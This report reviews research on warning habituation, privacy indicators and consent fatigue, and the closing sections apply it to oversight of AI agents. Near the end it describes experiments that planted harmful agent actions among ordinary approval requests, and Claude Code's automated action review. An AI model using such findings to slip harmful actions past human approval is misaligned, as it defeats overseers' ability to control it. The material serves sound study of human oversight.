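Dismissing 14 harmless notifications within a few minutes nearly doubled the share of people who gave away their location, and people answered that request about 1.1 seconds faster. The researchers showed a fifth group a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. This group responded no faster after 15 pictures than after one, so general fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

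The link to resemblance is less certain. The four messages differ in what they ask for as well as how they look, and a program file that turns up during a picture-sorting task is suspicious whatever the message looks like. The add-on result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. After 15 pictures, people also responded about half a second faster to the save-file message, even though it looked quite different and no more of them clicked through. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have learned where to click, which would be habit rather than habituation. A better test would show everyone the same request and vary only its design.

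*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title as the earlier paper, comes closer to everyday use. It reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment, which again showed that habituation spreads from notifications to warnings. Making the warning look different, or making people respond to it differently, reduced the effect. According to the paper, habituation can spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If so, teaching users what an agent's chip looks like would not be enough to make them notice it.

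### Warnings that arrive in the middle of something

Attention to a warning also depends on what else the person is doing. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied dual-task interference, in which people perform worse when they try to do two tasks at once, even simple ones.

Twenty-four people in a brain scanner learned which permissions a browser extension should not have, and passed a quiz on them. They then answered permission warnings under three conditions, with 18 trials of each. They disregarded 22.9% of the warnings that appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, 8.8% of those that appeared just after they had recalled the code, and 7.4% of those that appeared when they had no code to remember.

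These participants knew the rules and had several seconds to respond, but remembering seven digits still roughly tripled their error rate. Waiting until they had finished the memory task removed nearly all of the increase. Scans showed less activity during the task in the medial temporal lobe, which people use to recall facts such as which permissions are dangerous, and this may explain the extra errors. The people whose activity fell most also tended to make the most additional errors, although differences in activity accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between people.

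The researchers then worked with Google's Chrome security engineers to test the timing of a real message that offers to remove unwanted software. They assigned 856 people online to see it at one of nine moments, four in the middle of an activity, such as typing or watching a video, and five at a natural pause. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *People Ignore Software Security Warnings Up To 90% of the Time*, 74% of people ignored the message when it appeared as they were about to close a page, and up to 90% ignored it at bad moments. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* reports that people paid most attention after a video, after they had finished with a website or while they waited for a page to load.

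Ignoring an offer to clean up a computer is less serious than ignoring a warning about an attack, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how people respond to urgent warnings. Comparing responses to the message at different moments is more useful, because the message was the same each time.

### An agent indicator that looks like a notification

Vance and colleagues cite a count of 40,191 Android users who received about 26 notifications a day on average. At that rate, someone who ran a phone agent three times a week would see its activity indicator three times and about 180 other notifications. If the indicator looks like those notifications, ignoring them trains the user to ignore it too.

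Days without the agent might not do much to restore attention to its indicator either. In the five-day experiment, attention recovered because participants saw no warnings overnight, but phone users keep getting similar-looking notifications even when the agent isn't running. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested whether attention recovers while similar notifications keep appearing.

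These studies showed people a message or picture and asked them to respond to it, so none of them tested a passive indicator either. An agent's chip at the edge of the screen probably gets less attention to begin with. Eye-tracking studies of the camera and microphone dots on phones are a closer match.

The easiest remedy is to give the agent a sign that no ordinary notification uses. But phone makers want consistent designs, and it is more convenient to build the sign from the existing notification system, as Google does for Gemini. Users would also get used to a distinctive sign. At three sessions a week, it would take about seven weeks to appear as often as each fixed warning did in the five-day experiment, though the gaps between sessions would give attention more time to recover.

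Changing the chip's appearance at random would probably draw more glances. But users can't tell from a random change whether the agent is making a mistake, and they could learn to ignore the changes as well. It would be more useful to change the chip according to what the agent is doing, such as when it moves from browsing a shop to paying or sending a message. A user who glances at the chip then is more likely to catch something that matters.

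Timing is harder to fix for an indicator than for an approval prompt. The indicator is on while the agent works, when the phone's owner is likely to be busy with something else. A prompt can wait for a pause, such as the end of a video, because the agent waits too and the task is only delayed. A stop control can't wait in the same way, because the agent keeps working until the owner notices.

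## Who notices camera and microphone indicators

Among the signs researchers have tested, camera and microphone indicators are the most similar to an agent's activity indicator. To respond successfully to a harmful action, a user must see the indicator, understand what it means and act on it. Studies often report a single percentage that covers only seeing the indicator, or that combines seeing and understanding it.

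### The light beside the webcam

Most laptops have a small light that comes on when the webcam is recording. Hackers can switch the camera on remotely, and the light may then be the owner's only clue. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, tested how many people notice the light.

Researchers recruited 98 people through Craigslist, telling them the study was about how people perform tasks on a laptop. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing the puzzle game 2048 or watching a TED talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and its blue light came on. Everyone then took a short paper reasoning test on the desk in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds.

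The researchers measured noticing in three ways. They first asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened during each task. Then they showed a list of possible events, such as the screen flickering or a light turning on above it, and asked which had occurred. They also watched the recordings of the 94 people who gave permission, to see who had looked into the camera.

| Measure of noticing | Computer task | Paper task |
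|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or the recording unprompted | 27.6% | 0% |
| Picked the light from the list | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Looked into the camera | 48.9% | 4.3% |

The study's main figures, 45% for the video task and 5% for the paper task, are the shares of people who picked the light from a list. They probably measure fairly well who saw the light, because the recordings give nearly the same result. Guessing can't explain many of these answers, since only 5% picked the light for the paper task. The open question could miss people who saw the light but thought nothing of it, since they had no reason to call it unexpected. Of the 22 people who watched the video, 10 picked the light from the list but only 2 had mentioned it unprompted.

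All 46 people who looked into the camera during the computer task did so within four seconds, 33 of them immediately. People seem to notice the light when it comes on but not while it stays on, at least over ten seconds. If an agent's indicator works the same way, users will notice it most at the start of a session, when they learn nothing new from it.

On the list measure, 36% to 54% of people noticed the light, depending on which of the four computer tasks they did. With only 20 to 28 people per task, those differences could easily be due to chance. Whether people were facing the screen mattered far more than which computer task they did. But the paper task always came second, so some people might have paid less attention to the light because they had already seen it. The researchers found no link between who noticed the light during the computer task and who noticed it during the paper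 task, but only five people noticed it during the paper task, too few to rule out a link.

Not everyone who saw the light understood it. Of the 44 people who picked the light from the list for the computer task, 20 did not also pick "The webcam began recording". The other 24, about a quarter of the 98 people, reported both. The true share may be higher, because some people may not have realised they could choose more than one event.

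### Making the signal bigger

In a second experiment, Portnoff and colleagues gave 81 new people the video and the paper test. For 37, only the blue light came on. The other 44 also saw a red, see-through picture of a camera that filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into the top right corner and kept blinking. The whole display lasted ten seconds.

| | Light only | Light and red symbol |
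|---|---|---|
| Computer task: picked the indicator from the list | 40.5% | 93.2% |
| Computer task: picked "the webcam began recording" | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| Paper task: picked the indicator from the list | 5.4% | 59.1% |
| Paper task: picked "the webcam began recording" | 5.4% | 18.2% |

The symbol more than doubled the share of people who noticed the indicator at the computer, and raised it about elevenfold during the paper task. But it did not clearly help people realise that the camera was on. The differences in the two recording rows are small enough to be due to chance, and they go in opposite directions. Some people remembered only "a few red arrows or shapes". Others may have ticked the new option on the list, a red camera image, and thought that answered the question.

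The symbol was larger than the light, had a different colour and moved, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Blinking alone may not be enough, since making the webcam light blink once every two seconds in a pilot test did not make people significantly more likely to notice it. The hardware could not blink any faster, so the pilot did not test faster blinking.

### How Android's indicators behave

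Android has had camera and microphone indicators since version 12, released in late 2021. According to the Android Open Source Project, the indicator starts as an icon and then shrinks to a dot that stays until the user closes the app. The icon shows for at least five seconds, even if an app uses the camera for only an instant. The dot is green for both the camera and the microphone. On an iPhone, according to Apple's *About the orange and green indicators in your iPhone status bar*, orange means an app is using the microphone, and green means it is using the camera, with or without the microphone.

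To find out which app is responsible, the user opens Quick Settings, the panel that slides down from the top of the screen, and taps the indicator. The dialog that opens can also show an app that has just stopped using the camera or microphone, but only for 15 seconds. If several apps have just stopped, it shows only one. A user who glimpses the dot but finishes typing a sentence before checking may be too late to identify the app this way.

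Google has since added an indicator for location. Android Authority's *Android 16 QPR3 finally lets you see exactly which app is tracking* (2025) describes a blue icon in a test version of Android 16 that users could tap to see which apps were using their location. The earlier alert had not named the app. 9to5Google reported that Android 17 replaced the icon with a persistent blue dot. Tapping it opens a "Recent app use" dialog in which, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026), users can also change the apps' permissions immediately. The dot stays on for at least ten seconds, and the dialog lists every app that used location in the previous 20 seconds, both slightly longer than for the camera.

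Maps, weather and delivery apps have good reasons to use location, so when the blue dot appears, usually nothing is wrong. It is therefore a weaker sign of trouble than a camera dot that appears while someone is reading the news.

### Unexpected use of the camera and microphone

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023) tested the Android 12 dot on 122 Android users. Participants opened simulated versions of four popular apps in the browser on their own phones, following instructions on a laptop or tablet. In two of the tasks, the app had an obvious reason to use the camera or microphone. In the other two, it had no obvious reason, and the dot was the only sign of this access. Each person saw the dot in two of the four tasks.

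After each task, participants said whether the app had used the camera or microphone and, if so, when. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the timing was also right.

| Task | What the app used | Correct with the dot | Correct without the dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a photo in WhatsApp | Camera, expected | 53 of 57 (93%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| Make a voice call in Messenger | Microphone, expected | 47 of 63 (75%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |
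| Publish a post on Twitter | Camera, unexpected | 4 of 63 (6%) | 0 of 57 |
| Find and play a song in Spotify | Microphone, unexpected | 2 of 57 (4%) | 0 of 63 |

The two zeros result from the study's design, because nobody could have known without the dot and the researchers excluded two people who claimed to have known.

When an app used the camera or microphone unexpectedly, the dot alerted 6 of 120 people. Before the tasks, all 120 had read Google's page about Android 12's new features, tried the dots in an interactive demonstration and confirmed that they understood them. They also answered the same question after every task, so by the time they reached Spotify, the last app, they had answered it three times and had good reason to watch for the dot.

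To answer correctly, participants had to both see the dot and connect it with the camera or microphone, so these figures don't measure noticing alone. A later step in the experiment helps separate the two. Guerra and colleagues showed participants screenshots of the tasks they had just done, including the screen with the dot, and let them change their answers. Of the 59 people who had missed the camera in the Twitter task, 6 now got it right, as did 4 of the 55 who had missed the microphone in the Spotify task.

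Absorption in a task can't explain why about 90% of these people still got it wrong, because nobody was posting or choosing songs at that point. The dot may be hard to find even for someone looking at a picture of it, or people may have forgotten what it meant within minutes of learning about it. Some may have clicked through without looking again.

In the two tasks where people expected the app to use the camera or microphone, the dot did not produce a statistically significant increase in correct answers. The increase was less than one percentage point for the camera, where a preview already filled the screen, and 13 points for the microphone. Someone who has just started an agent similarly expects it to be active.

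The researchers then built a more conspicuous indicator. A notification slid in for five seconds with a red icon and a sentence naming the app using the camera or microphone, while red bands pulsed along both sides of the screen. It didn't block the app. In a new experiment with 38 people, 19 got the new notification with each unexpected use and 19 got the ordinary dot. For the camera, 16 people with the notification answered correctly, compared with none with the dot. For the microphone, the numbers were 11 and 4.

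This is a large improvement, although some of the 38 had taken part in the first experiment and so knew what it was about. The result is also more encouraging than the one for the red webcam symbol, which people saw but often did not understand. The most likely reason is the notification's sentence, since users who read that an app is using the camera don't have to remember what a coloured dot means. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the notification also moved, pulsed and used more of the screen. It also doesn't show how people would respond after seeing the notification many times.

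### Where people look on the screen

Guerra, Milanese and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, used a phone's camera to track the gaze of 29 university students instead of asking them what they had noticed. The students answered quizzes and played games on the phone. Soon after each task began, an indicator appeared at the top of the screen for eight seconds.

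During the quiz, students looked at the standard Android indicator for an average of 966 milliseconds. During the game, the average was zero because nobody looked at it for the 150 milliseconds the researchers required to count a look. The indicator was equally bright and in the same place both times, so this looks like inattentional blindness.

These are average looking times, not noticing rates. An average of about one second could mean that every student glanced at the indicator for a second, or that a third of them looked for three seconds and the rest never looked. The tracker was also imprecise and counted any gaze within 250 pixels of the indicator. Every task had an indicator, so there was no baseline for how often people look at that part of the screen anyway. Task order may also have exaggerated the contrast, because the quiz with the standard indicator always came first, when any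 indicator was new, and the game with that indicator always came fourth.

The study also tried two animated designs. A disk that pulsed green and yellow held students' gaze for about 2.1 seconds in the quiz but only 0.2 seconds in the game. A small coloured streak that slid along the top edge of the screen held their gaze for less time than the ordinary indicator did, at 0.01 seconds in the quiz and none in the game. A moving indicator can still go unnoticed if it is small and at the very edge of the screen.

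In *Seeing is Believing* (2026), Guerra, Milanese and colleagues tested the disk on 14 more people as they watched videos and used apps, and again found that it had a limited effect. Gaze maps showed that people looked mostly at text and at moving things near the centre of the screen. They ignored parts that were static or at the edges, and a status bar is both static and at the edge. The researchers then tried a pop-up with text and animation at the top centre, which drew significantly more attention.

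*(In)visible Privacy Indicator* (2024) reports a much higher rate, with 63.6% of 44 participants recognizing the camera indicator under Android 12's default settings. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to three quarters, but even half is far above the 6% that Guerra and colleagues found for unexpected camera use. Both studies concern Android 12's indicator, so its design can't be the main reason for the gap. Differences in what people were doing and what the researchers counted as success probably matter more. Recognizing that an indicator appeared is likely easier than reporting, after a task, that an app used the camera and when it did so.

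In the webcam study, the noticing rate for the same people and the same light was 28%, 45% or 49%, depending on how it was measured. Averaging the phone studies into a single rate makes little sense. The lower figures are the better guide for a user who is busy with something else and isn't looking for an indicator.

### Would people notice more at home?

All of these experiments lasted one session, and there are reasons to think such tests overstate how often people notice the indicators. A new light or symbol attracts some attention just because it is new. Guerra and colleagues had to teach their participants about the dots because nearly three quarters did not yet use Android 12. Few phone owners have had such a lesson. At home, people see the dots regularly during calls and while taking photos, and studies of security warnings found that such repetition weakens attention over days and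 weeks.

Experience can help as well, because people can learn what a sign means. In the 2023 experiment, 4 of the 33 participants who already used Android 12 or later (12%) detected the unexpected use of the camera or microphone, compared with 2 of the other 87 (2%). Habituation alone would produce the opposite pattern. But only six people detected the use, and those who had the newest version of Android may differ from the others in other ways.

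In the webcam study's two experiments, by contrast, people who said a webcam had once turned on unexpectedly were less likely to pick the indicator from the list after the computer task. Only 5 of these 24 people (21%) picked it, compared with 81 of the 143 (57%) who had never had this happen. Portnoff and colleagues found this counterintuitive and suspected that some other difference between the groups was responsible. They suggested that people who now cover their cameras may have stopped watching the light.

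An artificial task can also make a study underestimate how often people notice indicators. People in a laboratory try to do what the researcher asked and may assume that anything odd on the screen is part of the study. They have little to lose if a borrowed laptop films them at a desk. In the Android experiment, the simulated status bar was inside a web page, where people may not expect a real signal from their phone. Participants also had to keep looking back at a second device for instructions.

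A single test also gives people only one chance to notice an indicator, while spyware may use a camera many times. If each use had an independent 5% chance of being noticed, a user would have about a 51% chance of noticing at least one of the first 14 (1 − 0.95¹⁴), though possibly too late to prevent harm. The chances are unlikely to be independent, however, since someone who never looks at the status bar will probably miss every use.

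These influences could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured by how much. A better test would run for weeks on people's own phones, trigger the indicator at unexpected moments and record whether the owner investigates. The three-week app-store experiment did something like this for warnings that block the user, but none of the studies described here did it for a passive dot.

### Recording lights on smart glasses

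The small recording light on the frame of smart glasses is supposed to inform people nearby, since the wearer already knows the glasses are recording. These bystanders did not start the recording, may never have seen the product and are usually busy, so they have even less reason than a laptop user to look for a light.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 people in China as potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers. They first showed everyone photographs of the indicator light's location and explained what the light means. Even so, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered such lights sufficient.

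Respondents could choose more than one reason. About 42% of bystanders said that the light is too small and easy to overlook, 39% that it disappears in bright surroundings, and 41% that a wearer can cover it. In addition, 37.5% of bystanders and 43.5% of wearers said that the light means nothing to someone who doesn't know the product. The most popular addition was a sound, which 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers supported.

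Other studies describe the same problems. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos about smart glasses, found that some wearers thought the light on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses was hard to see by day. Many bystanders did not know what the light was for, partly because it doesn't blink red, as people expect a recording light to do. One wearer liked taking pictures unnoticed by a fiancée who disliked being photographed with a phone. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites earlier work by Koelle and colleagues in which people found status lights too subtle and strongly preferred a physical shutter. A closed shutter shows that the camera is blocked, so bystanders don't have to interpret the absence of a light.

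This evidence covers people's opinions of the lights and doesn't show what share of bystanders see one. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, notes the same limit in a study that collected wearers' experiences and accounts of bystanders but didn't directly measure how many bystanders detected the recording. The opinions still support the laboratory results, because respondents gave size and unclear meaning as separate reasons the lights fail, and making a light brighter solves only one of them.

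### Knowing what the dot means

Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, studied how seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, five of whom had Down syndrome, interpreted phone indicators. The researchers watched them use a weather app on a phone that was secretly recording its screen and sound. All seven had used Apple phones, either their own or a relative's. None reported noticing the screen-recording indicator until the researchers brought it up.

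When the researchers asked what the indicators meant, participants often guessed from whatever was nearby. The red screen-recording sign surrounded the clock, and one person thought it meant "the time is blocked". People thought the orange microphone dot was about Wi-Fi or a low battery. One guessed, "somebody's spying on you?", and another compared it to the dot in an office chat program that shows whether a colleague is available.

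Seven participants are too few to estimate a rate, and this group may find abstract signs harder to interpret than most phone owners do. But one participant's support person, a woman with a graduate degree, also said she had never known what the microphone dot meant.

People could misread an agent's indicator in the same way, since it appears among the same symbols. Words would help more than a new colour, as they seem to have done in the pop-up experiment. A label such as "Gemini is ordering groceries" leaves less to guess if the user looks at it.

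People can also notice that something is odd and settle on a harmless explanation. In *Aware* (2016), a study of how phone apps use cameras and microphones, 56% of participants said they knew an app could use either one at any time without asking again. Yet when they heard an unexpected sound during the study, none of them suggested malware or a security problem as a possible cause.

### What people do after they see it

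Portnoff and colleagues asked people what they would do if their own webcam began recording unexpectedly. Almost everyone said they would try to fix the problem, most often by covering the lens or getting help. The researchers did not measure whether anyone who saw the webcam light in the laboratory did anything about it.

People who had actually experienced this were much calmer. In a separate online survey of 492 people, 19 said that their webcam light had come on when they were not using the camera. Eighteen believed that this was normal or that somebody had made a mistake. The nineteenth had a virus that locked the computer and demanded money, and covered the webcam with black tape. Most of the eighteen may have been right, since programs do open the camera for innocent reasons. But if a hacker had turned the camera on, seeing the light would not have protected them.

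The hypothetical question tells people that the recording is unwanted, so it doesn't test whether they would discover that on their own. The smart-glasses survey by Wang and colleagues has the same weakness, because its answers assume that bystanders already know someone is filming them. Depending on the setting, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would respond to being recorded. Between 52% and 80% would avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop. In most settings only 10% to 15% would accept being recorded, although 35% would do so in a meeting at work. The share of all bystanders who would protest is smaller, because they first have to see the light and recognise it.

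Some people cover their camera when they aren't using it. Of the 24 laboratory participants who said a webcam had once turned on unexpectedly, 7 (29%) now did this, compared with 14 of the 143 others (10%). The experience may have prompted them to cover it, or people who worry about cameras may be more likely both to cover them and to remember such an event.

A user may also need to find out which app is responsible before acting, but the tools for that are not well known. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) reports on focus groups about Apple's App Privacy Report, a log of what each app has accessed and which internet addresses it has contacted. All the participants said privacy mattered to them, and half had taken steps such as changing permissions, but none had heard of the report. They liked the idea when the researchers showed it to them, but could not tell what the listed addresses were or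 whether an app needed to contact them. An agent's list of its actions could be just as hard to judge if it records taps and web addresses instead of what the agent bought or sent.

The clearest case of someone acting on an indicator comes from the study by Johnson and colleagues. One woman could not explain the screen-recording sign beyond saying it was red. But once the researchers drew her attention to it, she opened the phone's settings and turned the recording off.

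## How people answer repeated permission and consent requests

People can overlook a dot at the edge of the screen, but they have to answer a permission request before they can carry on, and most say yes. They may do so because of consent fatigue, because they don't mind, or because the designer has hidden the button for saying no. To establish fatigue, researchers have to show that earlier requests changed people's answers to later ones.

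### A dialog that looks like a license agreement

Before people can use a new program, they often have to accept an end-user license agreement. Refusing means going without the program, so people learn to accept. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, found signs that this habit carries over to requests people are free to refuse.

Researchers showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Its 12 versions differed in whether the wording was polite, whether the button text made the decision sound voluntary, and how the default button was set.

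Polite wording and voluntary-sounding buttons both made people less likely to consent, although earlier findings in social psychology suggested the opposite. The data suggest that politeness itself had a small positive effect on consent. But polite wording also made the dialog look less like an end-user license agreement (EULA), and the more the dialog resembled one, the more readily people accepted it without thinking.

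Böhme and Köpsell's results suggest that people learn a response to a type of dialog. The researchers compared people who saw different versions of one request, so weariness with that request can't explain why some versions got more consent than others. The users already had long practice with EULAs. A familiar look seems to have prompted their usual answer, while an unfamiliar one seems to have made some people stop and think. The researchers used response times and visits to the online help as signs of who was thinking.

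A simpler possible explanation for the effect of the button text is that people learn they can refuse when a button makes the decision sound voluntary, and some may then refuse for good reasons. This explains the effect of politeness less well. The link to EULAs is also an inference, which the researchers introduce with "presumably".

Even people who use a privacy tool, who probably care more than most about what they agree to, accepted by reflex. If an agent's approval prompt looks like an ordinary permission dialog, users might approve it by reflex the first time they see it.

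### Permission lists that people never noticed

Early versions of Android listed all of an app's permissions before installation, and the user could either accept the whole list or cancel. The designers avoided asking later, while people were using the app, because they thought "over-prompting" would teach users to say OK to any dialog.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether the permission list worked. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through ads inside apps. They also met 25 people in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security.

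In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked at them, ten knew about the list but skipped it, and the other ten did not know it existed. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the estimate is somewhat more credible because two different methods gave nearly the same answer.

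Few people understood the permissions. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but 53% of answers included at least one correct option. In interviews, the researchers asked people whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

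57% of survey respondents said they had decided against an app because of its permissions. In the interviews, where the researchers asked for details, only 5 of 25 people could describe a case, and two of those five understood the permissions very poorly. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had acted on them.

There is limited evidence of fatigue here. Three of the ten people who skipped the permission list volunteered that they used to read it. One said, "I used to look...I just stopped doing that." Another had gradually stopped worrying about location because so many apps asked for it. About 90% of apps came with permission warnings, so people had many opportunities to tire of them.

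But the ten people who had never noticed the list can't have grown tired of reading it. Two of them thought the page contained legal terms, and they said they never read those. That looks more like a learned habit of skipping EULAs, carried over to a page that wasn't one.

### How often a phone would have to ask

A permission request makes more sense when it comes as the app needs the data, such as when a user looks for the nearest bus stop and the app asks for their location. iPhones already worked this way, and Android followed in version 6. Both ask the first time an app wants a particular type of data. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) worked out what would happen if phones asked every time.

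Researchers gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million permission requests by apps, or over 100,000 per person per day. Many were routine, such as checking for an internet connection, so the researchers looked more closely at 12 permissions that an earlier proposal had identified as worth asking users about, including those for location, text messages and browsing history.

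Apps used these permissions to obtain sensitive data 5,111 times per person per day, or 213 times an hour. Asking only when the user could tell the app was running would still mean 1,155 requests a day, or one every 50 seconds over 16 waking hours, which is too many for anyone to think about each one.

The phones gave users few visible signs of these requests. About three quarters of the 27 million requests came from apps that gave no visible sign of running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Android showed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps usually found the phone's location in other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests. Even a user who noticed it every time would have learned of very few location requests from it.

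Asking only once keeps the number of requests manageable, but the user then makes one decision for many situations. Someone searching for a bus stop may allow an app to use their location and then be surprised that it still uses it when the screen is off.

At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of the 12 permissions. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. They considered about half the unwanted requests irrelevant to the app's purpose. One participant said, "I don't understand why this app would do anything with SMS."

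Saying this to a researcher has no consequences, but refusing a real request may stop the app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues cite AppFence, an experimental system that let people withhold data from apps or supply fake data. It broke a third of the apps tested. So people might accept a request they dislike because they need the app, even if they have seen few requests before.

In a later field study, 131 people carried phones that periodically asked for a decision when an app used a sensitive permission. Over an average of 32 days each, they wanted to block 60% of the requests, so being asked repeatedly doesn't always lead people to say yes automatically. But the 60% is an average over the whole period, so they may have objected less by the end. They also may not have been willing to give up a feature to block a request.

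Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send the account's owner one sign-in approval request after another until the owner accepts. Uber said an attacker got into its systems this way in 2022, when a contractor who had not approved the earlier requests finally accepted one.

### Cookie banners and the quickest way out

Websites in the European Union need a legal basis for using cookies to track visitors, and many ask for consent through banners. These banners multiplied after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Most experiments vary the design of the banner rather than the number of banners people have already seen, even though such frequent requests seem ideal for studying fatigue.

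Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested consent banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one of three experiments, with over 36,000 visitors, they varied the number of choices and whether the banner highlighted or preselected consent. Highlighting or preselecting consent raised acceptance. When nothing was preselected and visitors had to allow each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% allowed all of them.

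As Machuletz and Böhme (2019) note in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, the banner did not block the page, so visitors could ignore it. Ignoring it had the same effect as refusing, so the over 99.9% of visitors who did not consent had not necessarily considered the request. A user who ignores a banner with everything preselected may be just as inattentive, but a designer could count that user as having consented.

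Machuletz and Böhme ran an experiment with 150 university students in two countries, using a consent dialog that blocked the page. Some students saw a highlighted "select all" button, which accepted every purpose for using their data, regardless of which boxes they had ticked. These students agreed to more purposes than students without the button and were less able to remember what they had chosen. They were also more likely to regret their choice when the researchers reminded them of it. Listing three purposes instead of one made no significant difference.

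The button made the difference in this result, which past banners can't easily explain because students in both groups had presumably seen about as many of them. The students' regret also suggests that at least some of the extra consent was not what they wanted.

People may agree to nearly every consent request even when the design doesn't push them to. In the first of two experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, most of the 228 participants agreed to every request, whether or not the design favoured agreeing. Because agreement was already so common, this experiment had little room to show an effect of design. The second experiment used designs that favoured refusing, for example by preselecting "Do Not Agree". Consent was 53% with these designs, compared with 94% with designs that favoured agreeing. This suggests that many people agreed because it was the quickest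 way to reach the page, rather than because they had a firm preference.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, had participants install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie banners they saw during ordinary browsing. Participants accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner used no manipulative design. Of the manipulative designs, hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect on their choices.

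In the Chrome experiment, by contrast, an extra click deterred almost nobody from continuing past a certificate warning. The difference is probably that the click in Chrome took people to a page they wanted to see, while the click on a cookie banner gets them a little privacy. They can't see that privacy and may not value it much, so even a small obstacle is enough to put them off.

In later versions of the study, the most recent from 2026, the researchers add that many people close banners without choosing anything. They also estimate that people would be better off with fewer choices. Their argument doesn't depend on fatigue, because choosing may not be worth the effort even the first time.

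Fatigue and layout can still reinforce each other. People who are tired of consent banners are likely to choose the quickest option, and the designer decides whether that option is to accept or refuse.

### Making people read the part that matters

If people answer without reading, a designer can make answering harder until they have read the request. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested "attractors", changes to a dialog that draw attention to the most important information. Some were purely visual, while others, called inhibitive attractors, briefly prevented people from choosing the risky option.

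In two experiments, participants doing an online task saw what looked like a request from their operating system to install software. Those shown inhibitive attractors were less likely to ignore clues that the software might be harmful.

In a third experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times while one of its fields contained nothing useful. The field then changed to show information they needed. Participants whose dialog had inhibitive attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with the plain dialog.

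Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it could not show how much repetition had harmed attention. In their 2014 follow-up, *Harder to Ignore*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups who saw the dialog only a few times before the change. With the plain dialog, people were about a third as likely to respond to the change after many repetitions as after few.

Dialogs that delayed people's answers worked better than the plain one, but some of them also lost their effect with repetition. The two that kept their effect forced people to interact with the text that changed, rather than just making them wait. A likely reason is that people can look at something else during a delay.

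It is less clear that these two designs would keep working over months of use. Participants knew the dialogs were part of an experiment and saw the repetitions close together. Over a longer period, people might learn to perform the required action without taking in the words. Noticing that a field has changed is also easier than judging whether a payment or message is wrong, which may require information that isn't in the dialog.

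These designs also take up time when a request is harmless. If the forced step takes three seconds and one request in 1,000 is harmful, users would spend 50 minutes on the extra step for each harmful request they met, and would still miss some. That much time may be justified for checking bank transfers, but it isn't for calendar entries.

### Fatigue or just a high acceptance rate

The threefold drop in *Harder to Ignore* is the clearest evidence of fatigue, because the researchers changed the number of repetitions and kept the dialog the same. But it shows that people stopped noticing, which is closer to habituation than to a habit of agreeing. The three-week app-store experiment found a similar decline in more realistic conditions, although other explanations are harder to rule out there. Böhme and Köpsell provide good indirect evidence of a habit of agreeing, but they varied how familiar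 the dialog looked, not how many dialogs people had answered.

The other studies don't isolate the effect of fatigue. The 2012 Android study measured attention and understanding at one point in time, apart from a few people's recollections. Participants in the 2015 study did not have to answer any extra requests during their week with the phones. The 213 uses an hour it recorded therefore show why asking every time would be impractical, but not how people would react. The cookie experiments mainly show how layout affects people's choices.

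In *Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, Kormylo and Adjerid describe "almost uniform acceptance" of online consent requests despite people's stated concerns about privacy. Such a high acceptance rate can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Suppose people want to block 35% of requests, as in the 2015 study, but accept 95%. At least 30% of all requests then go through against their wishes. People may have stopped reading the requests, but the same thing could happen on their first day with the phone if refusing took too many taps or broke the app.

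## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

When an AI agent asks permission before it acts, people approve nearly every request, much as they do with app permissions and cookie banners. Three experiments published between August and November 2026 tested whether people would refuse harmful requests planted among ordinary ones. People stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful actions, depending on the study and the design of the prompt.

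The largest experiment concerns Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In its original default mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval to run most commands or change files. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans to "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

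### What a 97% approval rate can mean

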